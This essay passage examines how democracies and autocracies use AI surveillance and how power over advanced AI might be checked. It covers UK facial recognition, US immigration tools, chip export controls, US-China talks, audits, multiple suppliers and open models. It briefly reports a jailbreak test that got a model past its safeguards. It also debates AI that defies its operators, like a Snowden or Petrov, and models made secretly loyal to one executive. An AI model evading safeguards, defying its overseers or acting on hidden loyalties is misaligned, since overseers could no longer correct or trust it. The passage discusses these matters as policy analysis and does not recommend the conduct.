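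The newspapers that published the documents won a Pulitzer Prize in the United States, whereas a newspaper that published such documents in China or Russia would probably close and its editors might go to prison. Their source faced criminal charges and has lived in Russia ever since, so the check depended on one person being willing to give up his former life.

### Facial recognition in Britain

British police scan faces from vans parked in busy streets, using live facial recognition like the system that caught Nikolay Glukhin on the Moscow metro. No Act of Parliament specifically authorises it, and the police rely on their general powers and on data protection, equality and human rights law.

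South Wales Police probably scanned the face of Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man, while he was shopping and again at a protest. He took the force to court, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. It found that the rules gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where, and that the force had not properly checked its facial recognition software for bias by race or sex. The force wrote tighter rules and later resumed scanning. Glukhin also won his case, but Moscow kept using its cameras as before.

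London's Metropolitan Police reported that between September 2024 and September 2025 its cameras scanned more than three million faces and led to 962 arrests. It counted ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people, but ten cases are too few to prove that the software was biased.

The low number of errors depends on the software's setting. The National Physical Laboratory, a government institute, tested the software in 2023 with a watch list of 10,000 people. At one setting it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000, or 500 for every three million faces. The Metropolitan Police uses a stricter setting, which produced no false alerts in the laboratory's test but catches fewer wanted people. At looser settings the software made more mistakes about Black people. A police force can therefore change how many innocent people it stops by changing the setting, without buying new equipment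 or asking Parliament.

British police have already faced this choice with another system, which searches old custody photographs for a suspect's face. The same laboratory reported in 2025 on how often it suggested a wrong match when the right person was not in the database:

| Person in the search photograph | Searches with a wrong match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
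| Black women | 9.9% |

These figures come from a looser setting that police had been using. Police leaders ordered a stricter setting in 2024, but went back to the old one after forces complained that the stricter one produced far fewer leads. Officers have to check each suggested match, which reduces the harm, and the government said it had bought a less biased replacement. The police wanted to solve crimes, and the people most likely to suffer from mistakes had little say in the setting, which is enough to explain the decision without malice or corruption.

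Voters could change this, but both main parties have supported the technology. In January 2026 the government announced that it would increase the number of vans from ten to 50, and it has been consulting on a law specific to the technology. An alert from a van also has less serious consequences than one in Xinjiang. In 2024 officers stopped Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime volunteer, after a false match and asked for his fingerprints, but he was able to go home, speak to reporters and sue.

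### Immigration enforcement in the United States

US immigration officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify since 2025. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases that hold about 200 million images. An internal government document said that people could not refuse a scan and that the government would keep their photographs for 15 years, even if they were citizens.

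Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said officials had told him that they treated a match from the app as definitive and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate showing that the person was American. If so, human review would be a safeguard in name only. In an Oregon case, an officer testified that the app had given two different names for the same woman. The government had not published an error rate for the app's use in the street, so outsiders could not tell how common such errors were.

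Immigration officers also get data indirectly, through local police. Police departments across the country share records from licence-plate cameras made by Flock Safety. In 2025 journalists found that local officers had searched these records thousands of times for reasons connected with immigration, and that some of those officers worked in states that restrict police help with immigration enforcement. Sania and colleagues find that a system with many owners can escape oversight because responsibility is spread so widely. But an official audit in Illinois did find some of the sharing, and Flock then paused its trial programmes with federal agencies.

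Lawful deference is a stronger defence here than in most of the other cases. Trump promised mass deportations before he won the 2024 election, so the officers are carrying out a policy that voters could have rejected. But winning an election does not make every method legal, and many of the people the app is meant to find cannot vote.

The courts matter most for them, and the rulings have been uneven. In July 2025 a judge in Los Angeles barred officers from stopping people solely because of factors such as their apparent ethnicity, language or type of work. The Supreme Court suspended that order in September. That month a judge in Boston ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. Officials in that case testified that analysts had worked through a list of more than 5,000 names, most of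 them from a private website that publishes profiles of activists.

One of the students was Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an article in her university's newspaper. Masked officers arrested her in the street in March 2025 and moved her to a detention centre in Louisiana. A judge ordered her release after about six weeks. The police in Xinjiang also held people for harmless acts, but no judge there could release them.

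## Should democracies try to lead, and what checks would they need?

Many people who know how democracies have misused surveillance still want democracies to build advanced AI first. They expect somebody to build it, and would rather it be a government that voters can remove and judges can overrule.

### The case for a democratic lead

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its own chips, build quickly, and deny its rivals chips and chip-making machines. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support. As more countries accepted, the remaining autocracies would be better off taking the same bargain than continuing to compete.

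The plan for democracies to lead comes from a fear of what a dictatorship could do with the same lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a state that owns "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and compares war between it and a state without one to a war between humans and mice. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side. Powerful AI might find the submarines that carry them, and there might never be a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response to a takeover by surveillance and propaganda. Defences against drones and hacking would need AI about as capable as the attacker's. And because each generation of AI can help design the next, a country that gets ahead might become impossible to catch.

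Amodei also considers a world in which several powers have such AI and none can defeat the others. Each government could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to defend themselves. An American lead that only deterred attack would therefore do nothing for Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Amodei wants more than deterrence, and he thinks a dominant coalition could limit what autocracies do with AI. He would treat some uses of AI against a population as crimes against humanity.

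In May 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, turned this into advice for Washington. Its paper *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, the gaps remain and Chinese models trail by only a few months. In this scenario, the Communist Party automates repression, and Chinese companies win customers in poorer countries with AI that is cheap and good enough.

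Anthropic argues that a large lead would also make AI safer, because companies level with a rival feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. A country 18 months ahead could spend a year on testing and still be six months ahead, but a country three months ahead would fall behind if it did the same. Amodei gave a similar reason for supporting chip controls in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. So did Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

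There is some evidence that Chinese companies take less care. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

Anthropic would gain from much of what it recommends. It wants Congress to make clear that "distillation attacks", in which a company uses fake accounts to collect a rival model's answers and trains its own model on them, are illegal. It also wants the government to promote American AI abroad. Both policies would help it against cheaper Chinese competitors. The Decoder reports that critics also pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps the US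 immigration agency track migrants. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* observes that the government's policy of racing China closely matched what the industry was lobbying for. Anthropic's later break with the Pentagon suggests that the company does not simply tell the military what it wants to hear, but its factual claims still need checking, especially those about chips.

### How chip controls are meant to work

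Training and running advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and a few companies in democracies control the hardest steps in making them. American companies such as Nvidia design the best ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print the finest circuits. A government can therefore slow a rival's AI by restricting sales of a few products, which is much easier than restricting ideas. The United States has limited sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022 and has tightened the rules several times.

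China's shortage of chips is the best evidence that this works. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at Chinese AI companies have named the shortage as a main obstacle. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. If the charges are true, some buyers wanted the chips badly enough to break the law.

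The effect on China's AI models looks much smaller. Anthropic itself puts American models only "at least several months" ahead, even though Nvidia alone should produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. It attributes the small lead to smuggling, chips rented in other countries, and distillation. Chinese engineers may also have learned to use computing power more efficiently. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the best American models in some respects at lower cost, although Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, thought this made the controls more important.

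Nobody can observe how far China would have got without the controls. Anthropic also judges Chinese sources by different standards. It believes executives who say the controls hurt, but suspects that officials who call them futile are trying to influence Washington. The executives have motives too, since they can blame a weaker product on a shortage of chips.

Export controls might also push China to build an industry that American rules cannot reach. The United States lets China buy Nvidia's fairly advanced H200 chip under licence. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as they tried to build their own chips. He thought the companies were probably many years behind. Anthropic replies that China's largest chip programmes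 began years before the controls.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department acted to limit remote access to advanced chips. Earlier rules covered the shipment of chips, but did not clearly stop a Chinese company from using chips in Malaysia over the internet. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that data centres serving such companies must identify their users, and that chips bound for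 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil face extra licensing.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the same agency had earlier advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power. The agency had also supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed one. The bill has passed only the House.

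Even perfect controls on the best chips would do little to reduce current repression, which can rely on simple rules and cheap cameras. They matter mainly if advanced AI would let a regime replace its police and soldiers. Amodei himself wrote in 2026 that transparency laws and chip controls "are not enough".

### Objections to a race

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente strategy would harm the United States itself and is fundamentally flawed whatever one's ethical or political preferences. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so the winner of a race might lose control of the AI it built.

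A lead helps with this only if the leader uses the extra time for safety. The leading country's companies also race one another. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause. Those competitors include OpenAI and Google, so a two-year American lead over China would not by itself give Anthropic room to pause.

A lead could also alarm the country that lacks it. Amodei describes a stronger version of his position, in which people can no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. A Chinese leader who took this to be American policy would have good reason to steal models, cut corners on safety, or attack chip factories before the lead became decisive. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it would have had to trust a rival that was already ahead.

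In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's government promised to put people first and respect other countries' sovereignty, and opposed "exclusive groups" formed to stop others from developing AI. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. These positions suit a country that wants to escape chip controls, and respect for sovereignty also means that other governments should not interfere in Xinjiang. But China's stated positions do not describe a plan for world domination. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology policy, compares Anthropic's beliefs about the contest to religious dogma and accuses the company of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

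A democracy that leads in AI might also not stay democratic. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the threats he fears, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. He notes that democratic safeguards are already eroding in some places, and that a government could get around the remaining ones because AI tools need so few operators. A writer in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, accuses him of refining this power and handing it to a military under a reckless president.

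Powers acquired for use against foreign rivals can also affect companies at home. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026) describes how the White House barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, from using the company's latest models in June 2026. Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from consumers. Its sympathisers suspected retaliation for the limits it had placed on the Pentagon, while critics replied that it had asked for aggressive government action and got it.

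Which country leads still matters, because American judges can overrule their government, as they did in Öztürk's case. But the argument for a democratic lead depends on judges keeping that power. If a government weakens its courts to move faster against China, it gives up the best reason to trust it with the lead.

### Talks with Beijing

The American and Chinese governments began negotiating about AI while the chip rules were tightening. Chinese state media called a September exchange "candid, in-depth and constructive" (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents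 (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted the two governments to use the talks to prevent misunderstandings and share good ways of testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails", but told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". The Chinese account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua said Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control.

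This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. How much further depends on what "involved" and "major" mean. An officer who approves a computer's list of a thousand targets without reading it is "involved", and each government can decide for itself which actions are "major". Neither account mentions a way to check whether the other side is complying. Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

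The understanding also concerns war, and places no limit on how either government may use AI on its own people. The incident channel may be more useful, because both sides gain if neither mistakes an accident for an attack. But it works only if both sides answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

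### AI that refuses

Checks on a leader at home can start with the AI itself. In Windows on Theory's *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, argues that AI can be built to follow people's instructions faithfully and report honestly on what it does. He thinks this would solve the technical problem but leave a political one. He doubts that governments would knowingly deploy AI that might act like Edward Snowden, who leaked secrets about mass surveillance, or Mark Felt, the senior FBI official who helped reporters expose Watergate. He has the same doubt about AI that might act like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack.

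He suggests that AI used in government should put the constitution and other laws above any official's instructions. He also suggests that its prompts and messages should be open to freedom of information requests, and that people should stay involved in important decisions rather than approve them automatically. No government has adopted the whole plan.

In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic adopted a related rule that Claude must never help anyone seize extreme power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It wants Claude to refuse such requests, as some soldiers and officials have in the past.

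A determined leader could get around such a rule in several ways. He could demand a version trained without it, since Anthropic's constitution covers its general models and allows for specialised ones that it doesn't cover. He could divide an illegal operation into tasks that look harmless, or lie to the AI about what it is doing. He could also change the law. An AI that obeyed Chinese law would have done little to protect detainees in Xinjiang. In a democracy, an AI that obeyed the law would have to decide what the law is when judges disagree, as they did over Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

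The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in *Symbiosis, not alignment* (2023) that AI which always tried to do what its operators wanted would give them so much power that someone would almost certainly misuse it catastrophically. More radically, he suggested that if liberal democracies allow advanced AI at all, they could develop it over generations as a shared social project, so that it existed alongside people without being under anyone's command.

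Nobody could order such an AI to round up the opposition, but nobody could order it to stop if its values turned out to be bad. The plan would also take decades, and a government that fears losing a race is unlikely to wait that long. Barak's version lets people correct the AI's mistakes, but it also lets them use the AI for anything the law permits.

### Can outsiders tell what the AI is doing?

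A rule against serving one person does little good if nobody can tell whether the AI follows it. Since 2024, OpenAI has published the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, and anyone can compare a model's conduct with them. Users can catch some problems even without a published rule. In July 2025 they noticed that Grok, xAI's chatbot, sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive subjects, and xAI changed the chatbot's instructions. They could see this because Grok was a public product that displayed its searches. A leader could escape this check by keeping different rules for secret systems, such as a model that only generals use.

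Outside evaluators can examine systems that the public never sees. Organisations such as METR in the United States and Britain's AI Security Institute already test some models before release. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Barak thinks a company without close competitors would be tempted to keep its best model for itself, and evaluators inside the company could notice if it did.

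Later that month Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He also said he would choose the person to oversee it. The accord might help expose a chief executive who was secretly making AI loyal to himself, but it does not restrain a president.

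An auditor also has a reason to be lenient when the company it audits is paying. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement when the evaluators become inconvenient. Evaluators would have more protection if the law gave them a right of access and someone other than the company paid them.

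### More than one supplier

A government that buys AI from several companies depends less on any one of them. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If one company had secretly made its models loyal to its chief executive, the other companies' models might expose this.

Using AI models from several suppliers is a stronger check when all the models must agree. Suppose each of four suppliers independently has a 10% chance of having a secretly disloyal model. If a drastic order needs approval from all four models, the chance that all of them are disloyal is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Now suppose a president wants help with something illegal, and each supplier is independently 90% likely to refuse. If he needs only one to agree, his chance of getting help is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

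Having several AI suppliers therefore protects a government from the companies much better than it protects citizens from the government. A president could also remove this protection by merging the companies' projects in the name of national security.

### Whistleblowers and legislatures

Employees may notice dangers that evaluators miss. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers. Such protection matters because companies can punish people without going to court. Until May 2024, for example, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it.

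A president can weaken the officials who receive complaints. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Automation could do more lasting damage, since an office staffed by obedient AI would have few people left who might report wrongdoing.

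Legislatures can make other checks compulsory and refuse to pay for abuses. Amodei wants new laws on civil liberties, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, because existing rights were not written with AI in mind. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches, but he thinks it would probably not stop the government from recording every conversation on the street. Such recordings used to be of little use because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could transcribe them and estimate each speaker's loyalty. He also suggests giving branches of government other than the executive a direct role in overseeing the most powerful systems.

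Legislatures have been slow to act. Frudd reports that Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human responsibility and human skills in a military that uses AI, but neither has passed. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is its own directive, which a defence secretary can rewrite without Congress's approval. The European Union's AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police but exempts military and national security uses.

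A leader whose party controls the legislature may never face a hostile hearing, and one whose party doesn't can still classify the programme or declare an emergency. Legislators may agree with the leader, as Congress did when it repeatedly renewed the law behind PRISM. Oversight is therefore strongest when power is divided between parties, which no law can guarantee.

### A shared international project

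If several countries owned the most advanced AI together, no single president could command it. The countries would share the cost and the benefits, and major decisions would need votes from several governments. No countries have set up such a project for advanced AI. The failed Baruch Plan would have done something similar for nuclear energy.

Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is a more encouraging example. The United States had most of the technology and began with about 61% of the votes. It later accepted a 40% limit on its share of the votes to keep other countries in. But satellites for telephone calls could not give anyone control of the world, so the United States risked much less by sharing them than a country would by sharing control of advanced AI.

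The country that hosted a shared AI project might seize it, and its soldiers could take over a data centre before any international court could meet. The members could reduce this danger by putting data centres in several countries and requiring keys from more than one government to run the most capable models. An agreement among governments would still not protect people from their own rulers, and any member dictatorships might use their votes to protect one another.

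### Giving AI to everyone

Citizens might also defend themselves with open models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have released some, although Anthropic reports that Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models private. Once thousands of people have copies, neither the maker nor a ruler can easily withdraw the model. Journalists could use one to search leaked documents without any company seeing their questions, and opposition groups could use one to plan a campaign or look for security flaws in their phones.

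Rulers can download open models too, as China's police did with DeepSeek-R1. A government also has far more chips to run them on than its opponents do. If it can run 100,000 copies of a model for every one they can run, they have far less power even with equal access to the model. The government can also stop its citizens from buying chips or renting computers abroad. Some open models also apply a government's censorship, as Qwen did when it refused questions through an American host.

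The main objection is that open models also spread dangerous abilities. A company can block dangerous requests on its own servers, but users can strip the safeguards from a model they download. Amodei reports that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. He also cites a study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 influenza virus. He admits that few people who want to kill at random have the patience for a project lasting months, but thinks this is weak protection when a single success could kill millions. Herd extended this worry to AI that could invent entirely new weapons.

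This objection is strongest for the most capable models. A government could allow open release only after outside tests for such dangers, and require DNA companies to check their orders, which American law did not require when Amodei wrote. Barak thinks society can cope with some harmful AI if responsible people control most of the computing power and defenders prepare in time. Under such rules, citizens would have useful AI that no ruler could easily take away. Their government's AI would still be stronger, and restraining it would still require courts, legislators and officials willing to refuse orders.
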